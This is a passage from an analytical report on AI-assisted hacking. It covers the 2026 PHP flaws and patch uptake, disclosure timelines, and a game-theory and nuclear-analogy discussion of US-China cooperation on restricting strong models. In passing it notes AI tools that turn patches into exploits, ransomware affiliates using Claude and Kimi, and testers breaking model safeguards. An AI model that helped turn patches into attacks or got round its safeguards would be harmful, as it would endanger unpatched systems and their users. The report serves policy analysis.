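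The PHP developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and the software supplier Chainguard released corrected versions more than six hours before the official fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying he had made the fix available to everyone, not only his customers. Chainguard's release also gave attackers the corrected code to study before most people could install it. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release and millions soon afterwards.

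IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 live websites on supported versions of PHP. Among sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them, 96% showed the fix within two days. Among sites on cloud servers that owners maintain themselves, 13% showed it after two days and 23% after two weeks. Some suppliers install fixes without changing the visible version number, so the true shares are higher.

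Across the sample, 49% of sites showed the fix after two weeks. The halving rule would have predicted about 15%, so it underestimated how quickly owners would update in the first days, though it probably overestimated the pace after that. Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services a day on 22 and 23 October, and then the pace dropped sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). On 19 November more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers were still vulnerable (Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026)).

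The assumption that a tenth of systems never get a fix also looks too low for PHP. About 24 million of the 43 million services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The PHP project published corrected source code for the newer of these versions, but no finished release for any of them. Other suppliers provide fixes for some old versions, so not all 24 million are without one, but the last row of the table may be more accurate than the second.

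So far the damage has been much smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Attackers took over a researcher's decoy server 35 times in late October, but he had set it up to make the attack easy, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three weeks after the fix, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet (ITPro, *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, 2026). Some experts concluded that the threat had been overblown.

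A better explanation may be that attackers lacked the skill to turn a working demonstration into an exploit that succeeds against many different servers. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has built an exploit that works against ordinary configurations, but it has not published the code. If a downloadable model could build one too while tens of millions of servers remained open to attack, the PHP flaws could become far more useful to criminals than they were in October.

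### When the fix gives away the flaw

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a patch fixes, and AI systems such as exploit_agent now do this automatically. If models that criminals already have can exploit the flaw, defenders therefore have a few days to install the patch, however long the best models stay restricted. Under the halving rule, about 96% of systems would still be vulnerable after four days.

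Restriction still helps before the patch appears, because it makes criminals less likely to find the flaw first. It also helps afterwards if the criminals' models aren't skilled enough to turn the patch into an exploit. Developers can add some protection by publishing the patch without explaining the attack. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. In the meantime, anyone can read the changed lines of an open-source program. Under the halving rule, 71% of systems would still be vulnerable when the 30 days end.

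From January 2027 Anthropic will also give maintainers 30 days' notice, instead of 90, before it discloses a serious flaw. It may allow another 14 days if they are making progress. The deadline is shorter because somebody else might find the same flaw, but PHP's developers needed 71 days even after putting everything else aside. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had to grant an exception or publish an unfixed flaw in most of the world's websites.

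### Weaknesses that no patch can fix

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027.

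Secrecy is more justified here than it was for PHP. A flaw in a program needs one correction, which every user can then install, but when an algorithm is weak, the makers of every program and device that relies on it have to replace it. Publishing the method now would help attackers long before most defenders could finish that work.

The drawback is that defenders outside the two companies and the governments they briefed don't know which of their systems to replace first, and outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third with a similar model might too. The companies' target of mid-2027 is about seven months away, at the long end of AISI's estimated lag. Defenders may have longer than that, because AISI counts the lag from a model's release and neither company has released the models involved. Even so, a small bank that depends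 on its software suppliers would struggle to meet the target.

### Who gains most

Glasswing's founding members include several of the richest companies in the world. They got a better model months before their smaller competitors and could use it to improve products they sell. The institute's researchers had warned that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders in this way.

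Anthropic replies that these companies' code runs on everybody's machines, so a safer browser or operating system also protects the clinic that uses it. It has since widened the help it offers. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic switched Claude Security to Mythos 5 and put $35 million of credits for its models towards organisations that help open-source maintainers. In October it began letting maintainers request scans themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

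The first answer works only where updates reach the clinic. The second mostly pays for more scanning, but there are too few people to check the results. PHP's developers have published 15 flaws since July and sorted through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Paying maintainers for their time would probably protect more people than giving them another scanner.

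Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, and there is a good argument for this. Software makers can see all of their code and search it for flaws before they release it. An attacker with an equally capable model would tend to find the same flaws, many of which would already be fixed. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to over 1,600 in November, which suggests that different searchers do find the same flaws, though such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in record-keeping.

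But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed or one machine that nobody updated, and the number of updates to install is rising fast. More than 17,000 new flaws a month entered the main US database in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo. Installing fixes in a hurry can also break systems. The US director of national intelligence said patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network in November.

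On this evidence, AI helps the defence most where one competent organisation maintains the software and installs the updates, as Mozilla and the managed hosting companies do. It helps attackers most against machines that nobody looks after, and giving a software maker a better model does little to protect those. Some owners have used a cruder solution, taking their machines offline instead of updating them. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets in October, the number of one manufacturer's control panels in France that IPinfo could reach over the internet fell from 1,324 to 131 within about a month, mostly for this reason.

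## Why rival states might share an interest in restriction

Defenders keep their head start only until somebody publishes a model as good as the restricted one, and no single government decides when that happens. American companies make most of the strongest closed models, while Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight ones. The American and Chinese governments would both have to want a longer head start for defenders to get one, even though each hacks the other.

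Some scholars in the United States and China think their countries share an interest in restriction. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In 2026, members of the two delegations published a set of essays about criminals and terrorists misusing AI. Chan opened the exchange with *AI risks from non-state actors*, arguing that both countries have a national interest in preventing attacks on their infrastructure and public safety. Two Chinese members, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, broadly agreed. People who join such a dialogue tend to favour cooperation already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the governments want, but their reasons are still worth considering.

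### Common targets

Criminals and terrorists could attack either China or the United States. Drawing on his time as President Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2026) warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that terrorists could use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure in both countries.

Chinese officials share part of this worry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, his first concern was the threat to social stability from deepfakes and influence campaigns, and his second was hacking that makes it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers worry less than American AI executives about machines escaping human control, but that cybersecurity is one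 of two large-scale dangers that have received special attention in Beijing.

Rival states depend on some of the same systems, which gives them more of a shared interest in restriction than fear of hackers alone, since each might be content for hackers to attack only the other. The PHP flaws of October 2026, for example, put websites at risk wherever their owners were. An attack on one economy could also hurt the other. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two professors, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the effects of a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic.

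That argument applies only to rare, very large attacks, such as one that halts Chinese manufacturing. Most of the AI-assisted crime that investigators have documented is closer to a gang extorting money from an Ohio school district, which does China no harm.

In a case from September 2026, Calif, the Californian security firm that had reported one of the PHP flaws, used AI to build a worm for WeChat, which more than a billion people use for messages and payments. The worm could take full control of an account within seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. If released, it could have compromised millions of accounts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the problem. Thorbecke takes this as a sign that Americans and Chinese can share information about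 such risks. The case is encouraging, but two companies handled it between themselves, and neither government had to give anything up.

### Attacks blamed on the wrong country

An attacker can make an attack appear to come from somewhere else, which specialists call spoofing. Chan worries that a criminal or terrorist group could make an attack on one country look like the work of its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

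The spread of hacking skill makes attacks harder to attribute even if nobody forges evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that ten intrusions a year into American power companies are sophisticated enough to look like a state's work, and that China carries out nine of them. An investigator who blames China based on sophistication alone is right 90% of the time. If criminals with strong models then carry out 20 equally sophisticated intrusions a year, the same investigator is right 30% of the time. Real investigators also look at the attackers' servers, working hours and choice of victims, but analysing these takes time. The White House publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack, whereas a president in a military crisis might have only hours to decide how to respond.

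Uncertainty about who launched an attack can also appeal to a government. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects to go unidentified has more reason to attack, and a state planning sabotage might welcome the presence of many capable criminals who could plausibly be blamed instead. The danger of misplaced blame therefore gives a government reason to support restriction only if it fears an accidental war more than it values being able to deny an attack.

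### Groups that threats don't deter

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend treating states and "rogue actors" differently. A state has territory, an economy and leaders who want to stay in power, so its rivals can threaten something it values. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its data centres. A terrorist cell with no fixed address has little that others can threaten, so the only dependable method is to keep the capability away from such groups by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services.

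The distinction makes sense for terrorists, but ransomware gangs are harder to place because their members have money and freedom to lose, and police can deter some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues also count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors. China is unlikely to accept a definition that includes its ally North Korea, but a definition that excludes all governments would miss the North Korean hackers Washington blames for WannaCry.

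Their plan also makes it more dangerous to blame the wrong attacker. It depends on each great power being able to sabotage the other's data centres, including by covert cyberattack. If a criminal or terrorist group could do the same, a government whose data centre failed would have to decide whether its rival had sabotaged it.

### The least restricted model

A criminal whom one country's AI companies refuse can turn to another country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage" and Zheng calls "security arbitrage". MacCarthy and Schonander point to an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. In hacking, the affiliates of two ransomware gangs paid for both Claude, an American model, and Kimi.

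Attackers can choose models from the country with looser rules, so people in each country depend partly on the other's rules for protection. This applies to China too, since somebody abroad could download a Chinese model and use it to attack a Chinese hospital. One country's restrictions can still help, because an attacker who has to look elsewhere may end up with a weaker model. How permissive a model is does not strictly depend on its nationality, since testers have also broken the safeguards of some American models.

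Chinese scholars who accept these arguments still set conditions on cooperation. Qi writes that preventing such harm is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, quotes a US-based commentator using almost the same words, which suggests that Beijing doesn't object to the idea. But Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI's abilities. He wants cooperation to target specific high-risk uses, proceed in small steps and leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. Zheng also rejects a blanket denial of the technology and says the purpose is to restrict criminals and terrorists without holding back either country's AI. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told the news agency AFP that China fears "security" could be used to restrict its technological development.

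These conditions do not resolve the hardest issue, because nobody can enforce a rule against particular uses of a model once people have downloaded it. To keep hacking ability out of criminals' private models, a government would have to stop its companies from publishing some models' weights, which looks much more like the broad limit Qi opposes.

### A game with two states

Two governments can share an interest and still fail to act on it, as a simple game with invented numbers illustrates. Each of two states either restricts its strongest models or lets its companies release them freely. Restricting costs a state 1, in lost sales and administration, and free release earns it 3. Criminals use any released model, whichever state it comes from, and harm both states.

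The result depends on how much harm a second open source adds. If one open source gives criminals all they need, it might do 10 units of harm to each state, and a second would add none. If every open source gives them something extra, each might add 3 units of harm to each state.

| The state | Its rival | Result for the state if a single open source does all the harm | Result for the state if each open source adds harm |
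|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | −1 | −1 |
| Restricts | Releases | −11 | −4 |
| Releases | Restricts | −7 | 0 |
| Releases | Releases | −7 | −3 |

If a single source is enough to cause all the harm, each state does best by copying its rival. When the rival restricts, restricting gives −1 and releasing gives −7. When the rival releases, the harm comes anyway, so restricting gives −11 and releasing still gives −7. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the probability that the rival restricts, restricting gives −*q* − 11(1 − *q*) on average, or 10*q* − 11. That beats −7 when *q* is more than 0.4, so with these payoffs restricting can be the better choice even if the rival is slightly more likely to release.

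If each source adds harm, both states still do better when both restrict (−1 each) than when both release (−3 each). But each state does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Releasing gives it 0 rather than −1 if its rival restricts, and −3 rather than −4 if its rival releases. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to restrict will hold only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 1.

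That cost could come from the rival's response, because each generation of models is a new round. A state that breaks its promise gains 1 at once, but if its rival then stops restricting for good, it loses 2 in every later round. If *d* is the probability that each round is followed by another, the expected loss is 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain of 1 when *d* is more than a third. The prospect of this loss deters a breach only if the rival would find out about it.

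The single-source version seems closer to the truth for open-weight models of similar ability, because a file that anyone can copy needs to be published only once. It also makes cooperation easier, but only if the harm is large. If one open source does harm *H*, a state whose rival restricts will also restrict only when −1 is better than 3 − *H*, so *H* must be more than 4. A government that looks only at the thefts and extortion of 2025 and 2026 might reasonably put *H* below 4, while one that expects attacks on power grids would put it much higher.

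A third supplier, such as a company in a country outside the agreement, may publish an equally strong model. If its release is certain and a single source is enough to do all the harm, each state gets −11 by restricting and −7 by releasing, so neither restricts. The two states still gain by restricting together if the probability of that release is below 60%. If each source adds harm, the third supplier lowers everyone's payoff by 3 but doesn't change which choice is better for either state. An outsider can therefore undermine restriction more easily in the single-source case, even though that case is the more hopeful one.

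Cooperation also fails if the hackers in one state attack only foreigners. Suppose one openly available source of the capability does that state 2 of harm and its rival 10. The state gets 1 by releasing and −1 by restricting, so it releases, and the rival, expecting this, releases too and gets −7. If both restricted, the rival would gain 6 and the protected state would lose 2. A payment from the rival of between 2 and 6, perhaps as better trade terms, would leave both better off, but it would also reward a government for having hackers who attack only foreigners.

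### The nuclear comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union together restricted the spread of nuclear weapons while threatening to destroy each other with them. They were the main powers behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire such weapons. More than 30 states have explored building them, and nine have them today.

Scholars had explained the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most countries wanted. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argued that most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and that the superpowers worked together to coerce the few that wanted the bomb regardless. This was feasible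 only because so few states had to be coerced. Working together also protected each superpower from the risk that it would take on the burden of restraining its own friends while the other let its friends go nuclear.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began cooperating to limit the spread of nuclear weapons after France and China acquired them and became more troublesome allies. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti was unconvinced. He argued that the superpowers cooperated mainly because each had become able to destroy the other, which forced them to stabilise their rivalry, and that Moscow's chief worry was West Germany.

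If Coe and Vaynman are right, a common interest in keeping a weapon from others can be enough to bring rivals together. Nuti argues that the rivals must first feel about equally vulnerable to each other, and American officials who believe they are ahead in AI may not feel that way. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had, a question the theory leaves open.

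Even at its best, the effort to prevent nuclear proliferation gave way when rivalry between states was intense. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the great powers is now eroding the whole system.

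States have also had a strong reason not to pass nuclear weapons to terrorists. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), argue that a government would do this only if it expected to stay anonymous, and that it would not stay anonymous. Investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of moderate- and high-fatality attacks on the territory of the United States or its major allies. There would be very few suspects after a nuclear explosion, because few countries sponsor terrorists and even fewer have nuclear weapons.

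The risk of being identified deters states from giving nuclear weapons to terrorists, but it is a much weaker deterrent for hacking tools. Lieber and Press found that governments put more effort into finding the culprit when an attack killed more people, and most cyberattacks kill nobody. There would also be many suspects, because anybody can download a capable model. A government doesn't even need to hand a model over in secret. Letting a company publish the weights makes it available to criminals everywhere, and no country treats that as an attack.

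Many proposals for governing AI still borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews them, including O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under that plan, member countries would regulate their own leading models, share the benefits of AI widely and together keep essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium.

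Zheng is more doubtful. He describes three things that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments tightly controlled the materials and technology, international rules made each state responsible for the companies and people within its borders, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He says these can't simply be carried over to AI, which is cheap to obtain, used by civilians everywhere and mostly held by companies.

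Of the methods used to limit nuclear weapons, controlling materials carries over least well to AI. A bomb uses up enriched uranium or plutonium that inspectors can weigh, while thousands of people can copy a model's weights without using anything up. Inspectors can count chips, so the comparison with uranium is somewhat useful for stopping new developers, but it is of little use for stopping criminals, who need only enough chips to run a finished model.

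State responsibility holds up better, because the United States and China can each regulate the handful of companies that make leading models on their territory. The moral agreement is the most uncertain of the three. Governments could declare AI-assisted attacks on hospitals unacceptable, but hacking itself does not provoke the horror that nuclear terrorism does, and the great powers hack each other constantly.

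### What inspectors would have to see

Many people think an AI agreement would fail because nobody could check whether states were complying. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, contrasted such an agreement with Cold War arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Sullivan, who favours an agreement, also says that counting missiles is much easier than counting algorithms and working out what each can do.

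Arms control is rare even for weapons that are easy to count. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle is that inspections must reveal enough to prove a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tests how this obstacle varies across 24 military technologies, based on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

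Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a civilian enrichment plant can hide a weapons programme. But few industries use nuclear technology, so a country can let inspectors into its nuclear plants without revealing much else. Cyber weapons look like ordinary software, and inspectors looking for them would need access to computers that hold a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone", and found that arms control had failed for almost every technology in it.

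*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the political side of verification with the test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific finding. They never agreed, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests.

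Daley expects AI to make this worse. He imagines an agreement to declare every large training run. To verify compliance, monitors would want records of chip use, power and network traffic. Those records would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do secret work, so governments would limit them. The limits would leave doubt, which domestic opponents would use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data.

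A legal right to inspect doesn't remove the difficulty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

These objections are strongest against limits on what governments themselves build. Keeping hacking ability from criminals requires less intrusive checks. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can see it, so a promise not to publish is easy to monitor. Outsiders can also test the safeguards on a rival's public service by signing up as customers. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were published.

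Under an agreement to restrict these models, each state would want to know that the other protects its unreleased weights from theft. But no laboratory will show a rival's inspectors its security measures, because they might use what they learned to steal the weights. Inspectors also couldn't rule out a secret transfer to a friendly hacking group. An agreement could therefore be fairly reliable at stopping open publication, which is the most likely way for criminals to get a strong model, but much less reliable at stopping leaks.

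Daley adds that checking can't create a common interest where none exists. Whether the interest is strong enough depends on what each government would give up.

### Reasons to refuse

A government may care more about staying ahead of its rival than about how well it does. In both versions of the game, a state that cares only about the gap between its result and its rival's will always release, because releasing alone puts it 4 ahead, restricting alone leaves it 4 behind, and matching its rival leaves the two level. Few governments care only about the gap. If a single source does 10 of harm, a state that expects its rival to restrict would release only if it weighed the gap at least one and a half times as heavily as its own losses.

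Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins". Hendrycks and colleagues consider this thinking normal, because states with no higher authority to protect them try to preserve their relative power. The United States and China also each doubt that the other would keep its word. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate but that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety.

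Publishing model weights also benefits states, China more than the United States. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so a rule against publishing the weights of strong models would do them little harm. Chinese companies, which have trouble getting the best chips, are trying to win users around the world with cheap open models. President Xi promotes an "open ecosystem" for AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on publishing. If a state's payoff from release were more than 9 in the single-source game, it would release even when its rival restricted.

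Washington is moving in the same direction for competitive reasons. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, the Associated Press reported. If American developers follow his advice, both countries will have industries that depend on publishing weights, and restriction will do both more economic harm.

The most awkward obstacle to restriction is that governments want these abilities themselves. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported in May 2026 that the NSA was already testing Mythos, and Anthropic had accused a Chinese state-backed group of using Claude for espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger it. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build autonomous cyber weapons because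 threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water is a powerful way to coerce other states. They think smaller powers without nuclear weapons might want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership. Such weapons could leak from each additional government that has them.

None of this rules out an agreement about criminals. The NPT let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and Dubber and Lazar urge governments to keep AI cyber weapons from rogue actors while expecting the same governments to build them. A government with a stock of secret software flaws also has a selfish reason to keep strong models from gangs. If a gang starts using one of those flaws, somebody will probably notice and patch it, and then the government can't use it either.

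But the same government has a reason to dislike strong defenders, because the maintainers and security firms that fix flaws for everyone would also fix the ones its spies rely on. It could therefore support limits on who may use the best models mainly to preserve its spies' access, rather than to protect hospitals. The agreement that best suits both powers might keep the best tools from criminals and independent defenders alike, leaving old flaws open for both intelligence services to use.

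Governments' own hacking also hinders modest cooperation, such as Chan's suggestion that the two countries share information about people who misuse AI. A complete American list of those people would include Chinese state operators, since Anthropic has caught several groups that appear to work for the Chinese state. Sending the list to Beijing would tell those operators which of their accounts the company had detected and how. China would have the same problem with American spies. Each government could remove the other's agents from its list before sharing it, but only if it could tell them apart from ordinary criminals.

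## States that shelter or hire hackers, and what earlier agreements achieved

Outsiders often can't tell which hackers work for a state. Some are government officers, some are contractors, and some are criminals whom a government leaves alone as long as they attack foreigners. An agreement to keep AI hacking tools from non-state actors would have to account for all three groups.

### Gangs, contractors, thieves and volunteers

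REvil, a ransomware gang of Russian speakers, wrote its malware to stop running on computers set to Russian or the languages of several neighbouring countries. In 2021 it extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS and hit up to 1,500 businesses in an attack through the software supplier Kaseya. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and its police seldom pursue hackers who have no victims at home. The gangs behaved as though the state had agreed to leave them alone if they spared domestic targets, though nobody has published proof of an explicit agreement.

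Moscow gives up almost nothing by tolerating gangs, which weaken its rivals and give its security services a pool of skilled people to call on. In 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, the leader of the gang Evil Corp, was working for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The drawback is that gangs choose their own targets. In May 2021 the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. DarkSide said it only wanted money, but the attack started a dispute between Moscow and Washington that neither government had planned.

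China makes more use of contractors. In February 2024 somebody posted online more than 500 internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the police, the intelligence services and the army. The files included target lists covering several Asian governments, and chats in which employees complained about their pay. An American indictment of March 2025 alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency ordered the work, and sometimes i-Soon broke in first and then looked for a buyer among at least 43 offices of the two security ministries.

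Competition between contractors gives the Chinese state plenty of hacking at a low price, and the state can deny involvement. But it has less control over contractors than over its own officers, and one unhappy employee may be enough to expose years of work. Contractors and freelancers may also steal from Chinese companies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye of 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, found one that had stolen from a private Chinese conglomerate. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, some groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones, and may have been building economic power outside Beijing's control.

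North Korea uses its own government officers to steal by hacking. The FBI blamed the country for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and United Nations investigators had earlier examined 58 suspected thefts worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. The money helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. Other states risk losing trade or aid if they steal on this scale, but North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that it has little left to lose. Its main difficulty is laundering the money, for which it depends on brokers abroad.

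Hacktivist groups can be fronts for a government. American prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that Russia's military intelligence service had founded, funded and directed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which presented itself as patriotic volunteers. They say the group tampered with the controls of American water systems and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. A front lets a state frighten people in a country it isn't at war with, and it attracts real volunteers. But it is much less useful once exposed, and a volunteer who poisons a town's water could start a crisis.

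Ukraine, like Russia, has used volunteer hackers, in a group called the IT Army. A Ukrainian minister publicly called for volunteers two days after the 2022 invasion, and the group's channel on the messaging app Telegram reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, according to Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*. Administrators posted Russian targets two or three times a week, including banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. An in-house team behind the public channel probably had links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence services. In 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime, but nobody can enforce them.

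AI may give states another reason to rely on volunteers. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross's guidance requires that the harm follow from a person's act in one causal step, or that the act be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to write an attack program and then launches it meets that test. Saito and colleagues argue that a volunteer who gives a team of AI agents a broad goal and walks away fails it, because the software makes the important decisions afterwards. The guidance would put that volunteer in the same class as a weapons researcher. No court has ruled on such a case, but if the argument is right, the more a hacker leaves to AI, the harder it may be to say what part the hacker played.

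### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. Both knew that spying for national security would go on. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between the two kinds of spying.

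The agreement followed two years of pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers and those who profited from them. In the weeks before Xi's visit, leaks to the press suggested that the White House was about to use that power against China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments*.

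Neither government could inspect the other's hacking units, so they relied on talks between ministers, planned for twice a year, and a hotline for urgent cases. The part of the deal that dealt with criminals is set out in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Each government promised to answer the other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, and to report back on its investigations.

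By August 2016 the US-China cyber agreement had led to two rounds of talks, agreed guidelines for requesting help, joint exercises and a working hotline, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. China also proposed a seminar on terrorists' misuse of technology, which Washington said it would consider, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*. But the two governments did not always agree on who was a criminal. In December 2015 China's state news agency reported arrests over the theft of millions of American government personnel records. It called the theft an ordinary crime, though American officials had blamed the Chinese state. Outsiders couldn't check whether the police had arrested the right people. The successor to these talks met in 2017 and then lapsed.

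The promise about trade secrets drew more attention, and at first it seemed to work well. FireEye counted about 60 active break-ins by the 72 groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall in two years and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

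FireEye's own analysis gives the accord much less credit. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army and campaign against corruption, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. These causes overlapped, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The United States indicted the five officers just before the decline began, which fits the theory that pressure worked, but Xi was also bringing hacking units under his own control at that time and had reasons to stop officers from selling their services.

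Some of the fall may reflect better concealment. If FireEye was noticing half as large a share of the break-ins by the end, the drop from 60 to 10 in its count would mean a real drop of 67% instead of 83%. Concealment could explain the whole fall only if the hackers had become six times as hard to detect. That seems unlikely in three years, so Chinese groups probably did break into fewer of these companies. They also moved to other targets. Segal cites figures from the Russian security firm Kaspersky showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

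The improvement didn't last. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), working with American and German researchers, had concluded by 2018 that China was not keeping its promises to Australia, the United States and Germany. An analyst writing for CNAS (2018), an American think tank, disagreed and found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. The two positions are closer than they look because the terms were vague. FireEye had often seen hackers take data that could serve an army or a company equally well, such as designs for navigation systems, and a government that steals such data can always say it was acting for national security.

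*State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025), an ASPI study partly funded by the US State Department, reports that theft of intellectual property by hacking quadrupled between 2015 and 2023, or grew about 19% a year. The rise looks steeper than it was because 2015 was already a quiet year for Chinese groups and investigators have since become better at finding intrusions. Even so, few people now argue that the 2015 accord restrains China. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that he hears less optimism today than in 2015.

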